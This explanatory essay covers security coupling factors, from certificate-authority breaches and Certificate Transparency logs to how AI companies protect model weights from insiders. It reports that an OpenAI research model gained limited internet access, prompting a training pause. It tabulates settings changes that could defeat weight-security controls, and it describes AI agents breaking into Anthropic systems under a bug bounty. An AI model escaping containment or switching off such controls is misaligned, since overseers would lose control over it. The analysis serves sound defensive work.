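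*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by Fox-IT's chief executive, had explained that eight servers were compromised together because they all belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers whose accounts a central directory controls. One username and password therefore opened every server, and the password was weak enough to guess by brute force. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and spent heavily on the room, but neither measure addressed the coupling factor, which was the shared domain.

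The hardware module did not prevent the false certificates, because it signed what the CA servers submitted as long as a key was active. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had no record of when they had used the cards. However, some servers had been automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which showed that their keys were active and available to the intruder.

The card for one CA, which served shop payment terminals, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder could control that CA's server but could not issue certificates from it. Nobody could grant access to the vault through the Windows domain, so even an employee with domain administrator rights could not have issued certificates without separate access to the vault.

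### Altered logs and missing records

DigiNotar kept the CA servers' logs on those same servers. Fox-IT found that the intruder had altered the logs and had deleted or changed database records, so the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that a server had issued no false certificates. Fox-IT's list of 531 false certificates is therefore a minimum. The names on them included Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing.

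DigiNotar had a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test was not working when the intruder began issuing certificates. Staff repaired it on 19 July, and it immediately revealed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they found, brought in a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the intrusion.

They had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's sites under google.com. Its serial number was not in the CA system's records, so comparing those records could not reveal it. Browsers of the time could check with a CA whether it had cancelled a certificate, but Prins notes that the normal response for an unknown serial number was "good", so the check failed open for certificates DigiNotar had no record of. On 1 September, Fox-IT had the status service changed to reject any certificate not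 on a list of known valid ones.

### How the interception came to light

From 4 August, someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections from Iran. Fox-IT thinks the attacker most likely planted false entries in the internet's address system, which sent people trying to reach Google to an impostor's server. Whoever ran the server could have collected passwords, read email and copied login cookies, which work like the session tokens stolen through Okta's support system.

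Victims' browsers sent requests to DigiNotar to check the certificate, which left a record of the attack. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent such requests.

On 28 August an Iranian user posted a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome had an additional check for Google's own sites, called certificate pinning, which restricts the certificates a browser will accept for a particular site. Chrome refused the DigiNotar certificate even though DigiNotar was in the root store. The intruder could not change this rule from DigiNotar's network.

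Pinning worked well here, but it protected only Chrome users visiting Google's sites. A browser maker could not keep such a list for every website, and a small site that changed its CA might lock out its visitors.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Its certificates took longer to phase out because notaries, lawyers and ministries relied on them. Most of the remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some after that, with extra security measures.

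### How a public log works

With Certificate Transparency, evidence of a certificate no longer exists only on the servers of the CA that issued it. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original design, which a later version has since replaced. In its most common form it works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA signs a draft and sends it to a log. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, but the CA is as responsible for it as for a finished certificate.
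2. The log checks that the draft's chain of signatures leads to a known root. This keeps out junk and identifies the CA responsible.
3. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
4. The CA puts promises from several logs into the finished certificate and gives it to the website.
5. Each log adds its new entries to a data structure called a hash tree, and signs a short summary of the whole tree.
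6. A visitor's browser checks the promises and rejects the certificate if they are missing or invalid.
7. Anyone can download the entries. Website owners, or monitoring services that they hire, search for certificates they did not request.

Certificate Transparency logs accept fraudulent certificates as well as genuine ones. If DigiNotar's intruder had needed to log the fraudulent Google certificate, Google could have found it in July. Logging helps detect misuse but does not prevent it, so a quick attack may be over before anyone checks the log.

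### An example with eight entries

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in these logs. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A hash tree applies the function repeatedly, first to each entry and then to pairs of fingerprints, until only one fingerprint is left.

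In a log with eight entries, h3 is the fingerprint of entry 3, h34 is the fingerprint of h3 and h4 together, and so on.

| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Halves | h1234, h5678 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

The log signs the root. Suppose a website owner wants proof that entry 6 is in the log. The owner has a copy of the entry and can calculate h6, so the log needs to supply only h5, h78 and h1234. The owner then calculates:

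- h56 from h5 and h6
- h5678 from h56 and h78
- the root from h1234 and h5678.

If the result matches the signed root, entry 6 is in the tree. Three fingerprints are enough because each step covers twice as many entries as the last. Thirty steps cover 2³⁰ entries, so a proof for a log of about a billion certificates needs only 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes. The owner does not have to download the log or take its operator's word that the entry is there.

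A second kind of proof shows that the operator has not removed or altered earlier entries. Suppose a monitoring service saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the fingerprint of h1234 and h56 together. After the log grows to eight entries, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The service recalculates the old root from h1234 and h56, then calculates the new one from all three.

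If the operator had meanwhile deleted entry 3, the new tree would have a different h1234. Each value would give only its own tree's root, so no single set of fingerprints could satisfy both calculations. Laurie and colleagues show that this proof needs at most one more fingerprint than the tree has levels, a maximum of 31 for a log of a billion entries.

The intruder at DigiNotar could rewrite the company's logs unnoticed because nobody outside had a copy or a signed summary to compare them with. Publishing a log's root hash prevents this for any kind of record, including a list of software or model releases.

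### How a log could show two histories

Both proofs compare a log with a particular signed root. A dishonest operator could therefore keep two trees that each pass their own checks, and show the victim's browser the one with a false certificate and everyone else the one without it.

The operator would have to sign two contradictory roots. If two people compared them, they would have proof of dishonesty that the operator could not plausibly deny, but someone has to make the comparison. Browsers usually rely on the log operator's signed promise to include a certificate, because requesting a proof of inclusion while the user waits would slow every connection. An operator that never added the certificate could therefore deceive a browser until somebody checked the log.

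Browser makers reduce this risk by requiring promises from several logs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, and at least two different organisations must run the logs. To hide a certificate from the public, a CA would therefore need help from two log operators, or from one if it ran the other log itself.

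Several log operators could still fail together, according to Hardenize, which monitors website security. A government might compel them all if they were in the same country. Most logs also run the same software, so one serious flaw could let an attacker into several of them. Counting operators measures how many separate owners the logs have, but gives little information about whether they share software or a legal jurisdiction.

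Chrome used to require that one of the logs belong to Google, which gave Google its own copy of every certificate but made every website depend on Google's logs. Google dropped the rule in Chrome 100, a change its *Chrome CT Policy Update* credits to better logs and after-the-fact auditing of promises. Google still required the logs to have different operators, so that certificates could survive an incident affecting all of one operator's logs.

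Chrome's check also fails open. Google sends browsers a new list of accepted logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that has received neither an update nor a new list for 70 days stops requiring promises, because it would otherwise eventually reject good certificates from newer logs. An attacker who could block updates for that long might exploit this, although a browser that far out of date has other weaknesses.

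### False certificates from Symantec

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a google.com certificate that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued it under its Thawte brand. Symantec said the certificate came from internal testing, and dismissed the employees involved. This was misuse by insiders, with no break-in from outside.

Symantec's first review missed many other test certificates that Google and Symantec later found. Google required the company to log every new certificate from June 2016. When an outside researcher found more improper certificates in the logs in early 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, another American CA, later that year.

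As their designers intended, the logs gave outsiders evidence that did not depend on Symantec's own account, and that evidence led to a penalty. But unlike most other website owners, Google had staff who watched for certificates in its name, and it also made the browser that could impose the penalty.

### The exposed signing key of a log

In May 2020 DigiCert discovered that an attacker might have obtained the signing key of one of its logs. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, explains that DigiCert managed the log's servers with Salt, a program that lets one central machine control many others. That machine was reachable from the internet because the hosting company offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log. A newly published flaw in Salt let an attacker send instructions to that central machine without logging in, and the attacker could have used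 it to obtain the key.

The attacker had used the servers to run other programs, which made the intrusion obvious and suggested that they had not noticed the key. DigiCert had no proof either way and assumed that the key had been compromised.

A thief with the key could have signed promises for certificates that the log never published. But Chrome would have rejected a certificate with promises from that log alone, and DigiCert ran its other logs on separate systems. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome cannot distinguish an operator's accident from malice, so Chrome's rules allow for the possibility that any single log may misbehave. Every existing certificate that relied on the exposed log also had a promise from another log in good standing.

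Chrome could therefore retire the log without breaking any websites, whereas removing it entirely would have invalidated millions of certificates. Chrome kept counting the log's earlier promises towards the required number, but also required a promise from a log still in good standing.

When asked why Chrome had set the cut-off about a day after the attack, O'Brien replied that an earlier cut-off would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, since the protection came from the other log. That seems right, because a thief with the key could have put any date on a false promise. It also means that some certificates temporarily relied on one log instead of two.

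In the public discussion of Rowley's announcement, Matt Palmer asked whether DigiCert's other logs or its CA also used Salt or had the same designers and operators. Others objected that he was trying to blame individuals. His wording was harsh, but he was asking about coupling factors. DigiCert had said that the systems were separate, but it did not say in that discussion whether they shared software or staff.

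### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs an address lookup service at 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Its monitoring did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also issued so many certificates of its own that staff could not review the alerts by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its names because there were too many alerts.

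On 1 September someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on the news forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two private reports and misjudged both. It responded after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list and pointed out that three were still valid. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had cancelled all of them by the next morning.

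Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. Someone there probably noticed the mistakes, but the company kept making them.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Fina says it kept the private keys in its own environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

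Most programs that use the lookup service do not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina's would have worked even if it had not logged them. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". The company runs logs and sells monitoring, yet it failed to watch its own address, which suggests that most smaller organisations are not watching closely either. A monitor that reports every new certificate is of limited use to an organisation that issues thousands. It would do better to compare the logs with a list of the certificates it has requested, much as DigiNotar's routine test did, and report only the differences.

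### Browser makers as a new authority

Finding a false certificate does not by itself stop browsers from accepting it. The CA can revoke it, but a CA that has lost control of its systems may be unable or unwilling to do so reliably. Browser and operating system makers can act without the CA's cooperation because they decide which roots and keys their products trust.

| Action by the browser maker | Example | Effect on existing certificates |
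|---|---|---|
| Block particular keys | eMudhra, October 2026 | Certificates signed with those keys stopped working |
| Refuse new certificates from a CA | Entrust, after November 2024 | Older ones remained acceptable |
| Withdraw trust in the whole CA | DigiNotar, September 2011 | Certificates stopped working |

Browsers can distrust a CA without proof that it issued a false certificate. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla decided to distrust Entrust because of concerns about how well it complied with security standards. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com.

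Blocking can be very fast. In October 2026 a researcher called Wayne proved that he had the private keys for eight eMudhra intermediate certificates by signing a short message with each key. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that the keys could be recovered in under a second. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), anyone with one of these keys could have impersonated any website.

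Wayne reported the keys on 17 October, and Chrome and Firefox blocked them the same day. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) states that Chrome users did not need to restart their browsers. Many other programs do not receive blocklists and needed a software update. Those programs may not check the logs either. Chrome does, so a thief trying to deceive it would still have needed promises from two log operators and would probably have left a public trace.

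The power browser makers use to protect users also makes them a root of authority over the whole system. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires a log to pass Google's application process before Chrome recognises it, and says that Google may change the rules. Somebody who could alter Chrome's lists of trusted CAs and logs could make it accept a false certificate accompanied by false promises to log it. Google publishes its policies and explains many decisions on open mailing lists, which makes an improper change easier to notice, but it is less clear who could overrule one.

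A decision in December 2026 showed how far this authority reaches. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys of a type called P-256 from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Hurst extracted the affected CA certificates from a public database and used the transparency logs to measure their use. He found 340, from eight organisations, and about 23 per cent of the web's unexpired certificates depended on them.

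About two-thirds of those come from Google's own CA, which Hurst founded, so the requirement affects Google too. Most of the certificates will expire before the deadline, and most site owners will notice nothing. Even so, one company could require changes behind nearly a quarter of the web's certificates with little more than three months' notice. A CA cannot easily refuse, because few customers would pay for certificates that produce a warning in Chrome.

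### One weak algorithm under both safeguards

Google gave increased urgency as its reason, a day after the US government issued a warning. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The government said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". It did not name the affected systems.

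*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that P-256 and similar methods are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda maintains widely used encryption software, but this conclusion is an inference from what the NSA's accompanying guidance told people to replace.

If it is correct, P-256 is a coupling factor between the CAs and the logs meant to expose them. Laurie and colleagues required every log to sign with either P-256 or RSA, an older method. An attacker who could forge P-256 signatures could imitate a CA and two logs that used P-256 keys. The resulting certificate would carry forged promises to log it from two different operators, neither of which had seen it. Requiring logs from more operators would not help if all those logs used P-256. Google's announcement covers CA keys but does not mention the logs' keys.

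### Merkle Tree Certificates

Valsorda and Google both want the web to move to signatures that can withstand a quantum computer. These are much larger. One common replacement needs 2,420 bytes, while today's signatures can be as short as 64. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that if the existing system switched to that replacement, a CA's signature and promises from two logs would total 7,260 bytes on every new connection. Tech Times (2026) reports in *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* that a simple switch could break roughly 5 per cent of connections on real networks.

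Merkle Tree Certificates, named after the hash tree's inventor, Ralph Merkle, reduce this by combining logging with issuing. The CA works as follows:

1. It checks that the applicant controls the website, as before.
2. It adds an entry to a log of its own and signs the new state of the log.
3. Outside organisations called cosigners check that the CA has only added entries and removed none. Some also keep a public copy. They then sign the new state too.
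4. The CA gives the website a certificate made up of the entry, a proof that it is in the tree, and the signatures.

This closes one gap in the older system, in which a browser had to rely on a promise that the entry would appear in a log. The certificate itself now contains proof that the entry is there.

The version with all the signatures is still large, because three 2,420-byte signatures take up the same 7,260 bytes as before. A website can obtain a smaller second version a little later. Browsers download summaries of the logs in the background, after checking the cosigners' signatures, so the website needs to send only the entry and its proof. A browser without recent summaries gets the larger version.

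| | Certificate Transparency | Merkle Tree Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Log operators, some of which are also CAs | The CA that issues the certificates |
| Who checks it | Monitors and auditors, usually afterwards | Cosigners before the browser accepts a certificate, and monitors afterwards |
| What the browser receives | The CA's signature and the logs' promises | A proof of inclusion, with cosigners' signatures if the browser lacks a recent summary |
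| What a thief with the CA's key would still need | Promises from at least two log operators | Signatures from enough cosigners |

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that nobody can issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. That depends on the cosigners, because a CA and enough dishonest cosigners could approve a tree that nobody else had seen. A cosigner that checks only for removed entries does not ensure that outsiders can read the log, so browsers will need to require some cosigners that publish copies. The design also lets CAs and cosigners delete entries that expired long ago to keep the logs manageable, so an investigator who discovers an old intrusion may have to find somebody who kept an archive.

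The cosigners also do not judge whether a certificate is genuine. They would have approved Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 because Fina added them to the record properly, and Cloudflare would still have had to notice them.

Google and Cloudflare began with a trial of about 1,000 certificates, according to TechSpot, each with an ordinary certificate as a fallback. Google opened applications for test cosigners in July 2026 (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Public use is due to start in early 2027 with established log operators, and Google plans to admit other CAs to a new root store in the third quarter. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, has also chosen the design. Apple's version of the rules calls for three cosignatures and certificates that last seven days (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*).

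Google wants new CAs to prove themselves first as cosigners that keep copies of other CAs' logs. It is also considering replacing annual audits with continuous public monitoring. Both ideas would base trust on evidence that outsiders can check, which is an improvement on relying on an auditor the CA pays.

However, the same few companies will hold several of the roles. Google makes the browser, sets the rules for its root store, and runs a CA and logs. Cloudflare runs logs, delivers many of the websites that need certificates, and plans to become a CA. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare has applied to four root programmes. If a company could count as a cosigner for its own CA, a requirement for three signatures might provide only two outside checks. Cosigners would be even less independent if they ran on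 the same cloud or their administrators logged in through the same identity provider.

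## How AI developers guard models against their own administrators

Some AI companies have begun to publish how they protect their models' weights. The controls they describe would hinder a thief who had stolen one employee's login, but the companies disclose less about who could switch those controls off.

### Anthropic's controls in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added, many of which other security-conscious companies already used.

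The table lists five of them. The last column is an inference from how such controls usually work, not a list of known weaknesses at Anthropic.

| Control | What Anthropic describes | A change of settings that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorisation for weights | An employee uses a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. Access expires automatically | Appoint a new approver, or register a new key to an approver's account |
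| Limits on outgoing data | Data can leave the systems that hold the weights only at a restricted rate | Raise the limit, or exempt one destination |
| Approved-software list | Company devices refuse to run programs that are not on the list | Add a program to the list |
| Change control | Some code changes need extra reviews, programmers must sign their changes, and designated teams own critical parts | Give a critical part to another team |
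| Central monitoring | Security records go to one place, where software analyses them and raises alerts | Switch off an alert, or keep the records for a shorter time |

Anthropic considers the limit on outgoing data the most unusual of these. It works because model weights are very large. Copying 2 terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits) through a connection limited to 10 million bits a second would take about 18.5 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At 1 billion bits a second, it would take less than 4.5 hours, so an administrator who could raise the limit for one night would undo most of the protection. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them over time.

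Anthropic's report does not state who administers any of the five controls. It comes closest on change control, where it mentions designated teams but does not name them or explain who appoints them. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still shows plans from October 2024 for the security team to review infrastructure changes and for an "Executive Risk Council", sponsored by senior management, to oversee the security programme. This arrangement would let the security team check engineers but would do little to check senior managers.

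Anthropic also lists single sign-on among its access controls. If staff sign in to the approval system, the software list and the central logs through one identity provider, that provider's administrators have some power over all three. Anthropic may well have separated these, but outsiders cannot tell from what it has published. It wrote in 2025 that it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Anyone who can grant an exception to a control should count as one of its administrators.

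Companies have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of administrators would help an intruder choose whom to attack. But a company could state, without identifying anyone, that no single role can change both the approval system and its logs.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and then to release.

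OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than finding the engineers responsible for each job, but still slow compared with automated software. At the rate of 2,900 login attempts a minute that Microsoft reported in the ConnectWise attack, a program could make about 1,700 attempts in 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so any delay in alerting the person who gives it adds to the total and could easily matter more.

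A central halt is itself a shared authority. Anyone able to disable it could remove the protection from every job that relies on it, and anyone able to trigger it could interrupt all those jobs. Its value against an insider therefore depends on who may order a halt, who may overrule that order, and whether the system accepts orders when the company's main login service is down or controlled by an intruder. The 35-second figure measures only the speed of a halt.

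### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

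The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The standard's promise of protection therefore covered the employees least able to steal the weights, but not those who worked with the weights.

Anthropic's two-party authorisation is aimed largely at the second group, because they are the people who can request access. But the amendment meant that Anthropic did not commit to making its defences strong enough to stop them. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

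The exclusion may also weaken the standard's protection against outsiders. Anthropic still committed to being highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals. But if criminals took over the account of an employee with access to the weights, and got past the physical keys and device checks, they would probably also get past any control too weak to stop that employee.

### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

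Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres. In late 2025 a critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The argument went as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Copies of the weights run on machines in many data centres belonging to the three cloud companies.
3. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved it, an espionage team there could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
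4. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights, for example from a machine's memory.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against some of the attackers it had named.

The critic guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic had promised more in the policy than it could deliver.

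Anthropic staff replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud where Claude ran. They also said that the May 2025 amendment had already excluded this threat from the standard, because people at a cloud company who had access to the weights were also insiders. One employee added that the partners had fewer relevant people than Anthropic. The employee thought, but was not certain, that someone who could log in to the machines without authorised access to the weights would find it difficult to copy them.

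The critic objected that few readers would take "insider" to include another company's executives. They also pointed out that if the exclusion covered only people with authorised access, an executive who ordered a theft but lacked that access would still be in scope.

The critic has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, and the footnote that defines insiders is attached to those words. The practical danger is harder to judge. Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with particular partners. Amazon states that its servers give staff no way to read customers' data in memory. A cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would also face criminal charges and lose the trust of its other customers. But the attacks on confidential computing published in autumn 2025 succeeded against some protected processors when the attacker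 could open the server.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Its notes on the changes from version 3.0 to 3.3 do not mention insiders or cloud companies' staff, so they neither announce a return to the earlier promise nor settle the dispute.

Two of the 2026 changes give people outside management more influence. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. In March, Anthropic published a broader policy for employees who want to report a breach or ask informally whether one has occurred. These measures could help if the insider were a senior manager, although neither would stop that person from using an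 administrator role.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for rating the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The scale ranks systems by the most capable attackers they could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
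| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers outsiders similar to those SL3 covers, such as criminal groups and corporate espionage teams, but it requires less protection against insiders. A reader who assumed from the similar names that the two were equivalent would overestimate what Anthropic had committed to.

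The scale describes attackers, so it does not directly measure how many safeguards depend on one authority. But if one administrator could alter every control around the weights, a company claiming SL3 or above would have trouble explaining how it would stop that administrator.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into detailed requirements. It is a draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that does not mean their employers endorse or follow the draft.

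The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's support. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A company would also need many ordinary controls.

The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed programs could run in an enclave, and nobody could write code there interactively. Equipment at the edge would physically limit how fast data could leave. This limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the output staff need, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. To move a full copy of the weights to another building, staff would have to carry it on an encrypted device.

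Two people would have to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them would come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A company could enforce this with an approval system or by splitting a secret key between the two people.

A key can be split between two custodians. If the key is 1011 in binary, the first custodian might receive the random digits 0110. The second then receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ. Either share alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys, so it gives its holder no information about the key. Writing a 1 wherever the two shares differ, and a 0 elsewhere, restores 1011. Real keys are far longer but are split the same way.

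The draft accepts either an approval system or a key split between custodians, but the two give quite different protection against an administrator. At the fictional company, the administrator could replace the reviewers in an approval system, whereas no administrator can reset the missing half of a key. The company must still protect the machine where the custodians combine the halves and plan for the loss of either half.

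The draft requires encrypted connections between two buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's product would then leave the other device's encryption in place. In its explanation of this control, which the draft reproduces, NIST gives protection against "common mode failures" as a reason for using different suppliers. NIST also warns that running different products adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

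For each measure, the table lists the authority it limits and an authority that could remain. Some entries in the last column are inferences from what the draft requires.

| Measure | Authority that it limits | Authority that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connections | Cloud consoles and login suppliers on the internet | Whoever runs the login system inside |
| Two-party authorisation | Any one employee | Whoever administers the approval system, unless the company splits the key |
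| Physical limit on outgoing data | Administrators who work only through software | Staff who install or replace the equipment |
| AI chips that block the host computer from reading their memory | Administrators of the host computer | The chip's manufacturer |
| Encryption devices from two suppliers | Either supplier | Staff who configure both devices |

The manufacturer has especially broad authority because the AI chips would accept only firmware (their built-in software) that it had signed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could change the firmware could disable the chip's other protections. Someone who took over the manufacturer's signing process could therefore threaten every enclave that used its chips, much as the SolarWinds attackers reached customers through genuinely signed software. The draft recommends that companies use several suppliers where feasible,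 but few manufacturers make advanced AI chips.

The draft also lets a company certify its own buildings. It adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but the company's chief security officer or site security manager gives the approval instead of the government. Thiergart and colleagues list this self-approval as an open question. They also doubt whether private background checks are enough for this level, because companies cannot investigate people as governments can.

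Because the draft covers only long-term preparations, it has no general rules for audit logs, and its section on identification covers AI chips but not people. It does require tamper-evident records of the checks on what the chips are running. Companies would have to take the rest from existing standards. Until a fuller version incorporates those standards, a company could meet the draft's requirements and still let one administrator control both the staff accounts and the logs inside the isolated network.

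### The NIST draft on AI data centres

In summer 2026 NIST published SP 800-239, a draft that covers AI data centres more generally, and accepted comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the draft as voluntary for private companies but likely to influence government contracts.

The draft names insiders as a threat. It recommends giving users, devices and programs only the access they need, checking them continuously, and requiring a person's involvement in critical operations such as deploying a model. The last measure would support a deployment gate, although one person's approval is weaker than two-party authorisation. NIST also calls the gateway through which requests reach AI systems "a critical security chokepoint". One gateway is easier to monitor than many, but its administrator gains power over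 everything that passes through it.

Unlike the SL5 draft, NIST's draft leaves personnel, buildings and the supply chain to a related project. It divides responsibility among data centre operators, their customers and the owners of models, with more emphasis on the operators. The final version could help with the dispute over cloud staff by specifying which of these parties must prevent an operator's employees from reaching a customer's weights.

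### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's internal systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. The test gave limited evidence about how well Anthropic had separated its systems.

Most public information about the incident comes from a draft report by Cathedral that The Washington Post reviewed, and from Anthropic's response. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of these messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*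 (凤凰网, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had first spent several days trying to break into its own software without success, and that they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

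Cathedral presented the intrusion as a warning to every American company that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral maintained that it had accessed as little data as possible.

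Cathedral and Anthropic both had interests at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called the problem common and difficult.

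The result suggests that breaking into Anthropic's business software did not automatically give access to its models, as one would hope if different authorities controlled them. But if Cathedral did keep its access to a minimum, its agents may have stopped before they tested the barriers around the weights. A hostile intruder could have spent weeks searching the Slack messages for passwords, as Midnight Blizzard did with Microsoft's email. It is also unclear from the public accounts what the "IT systems" could do. Access to a list of equipment would be much less serious than the ability to reset an employee's login.

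### AI agents as credential holders

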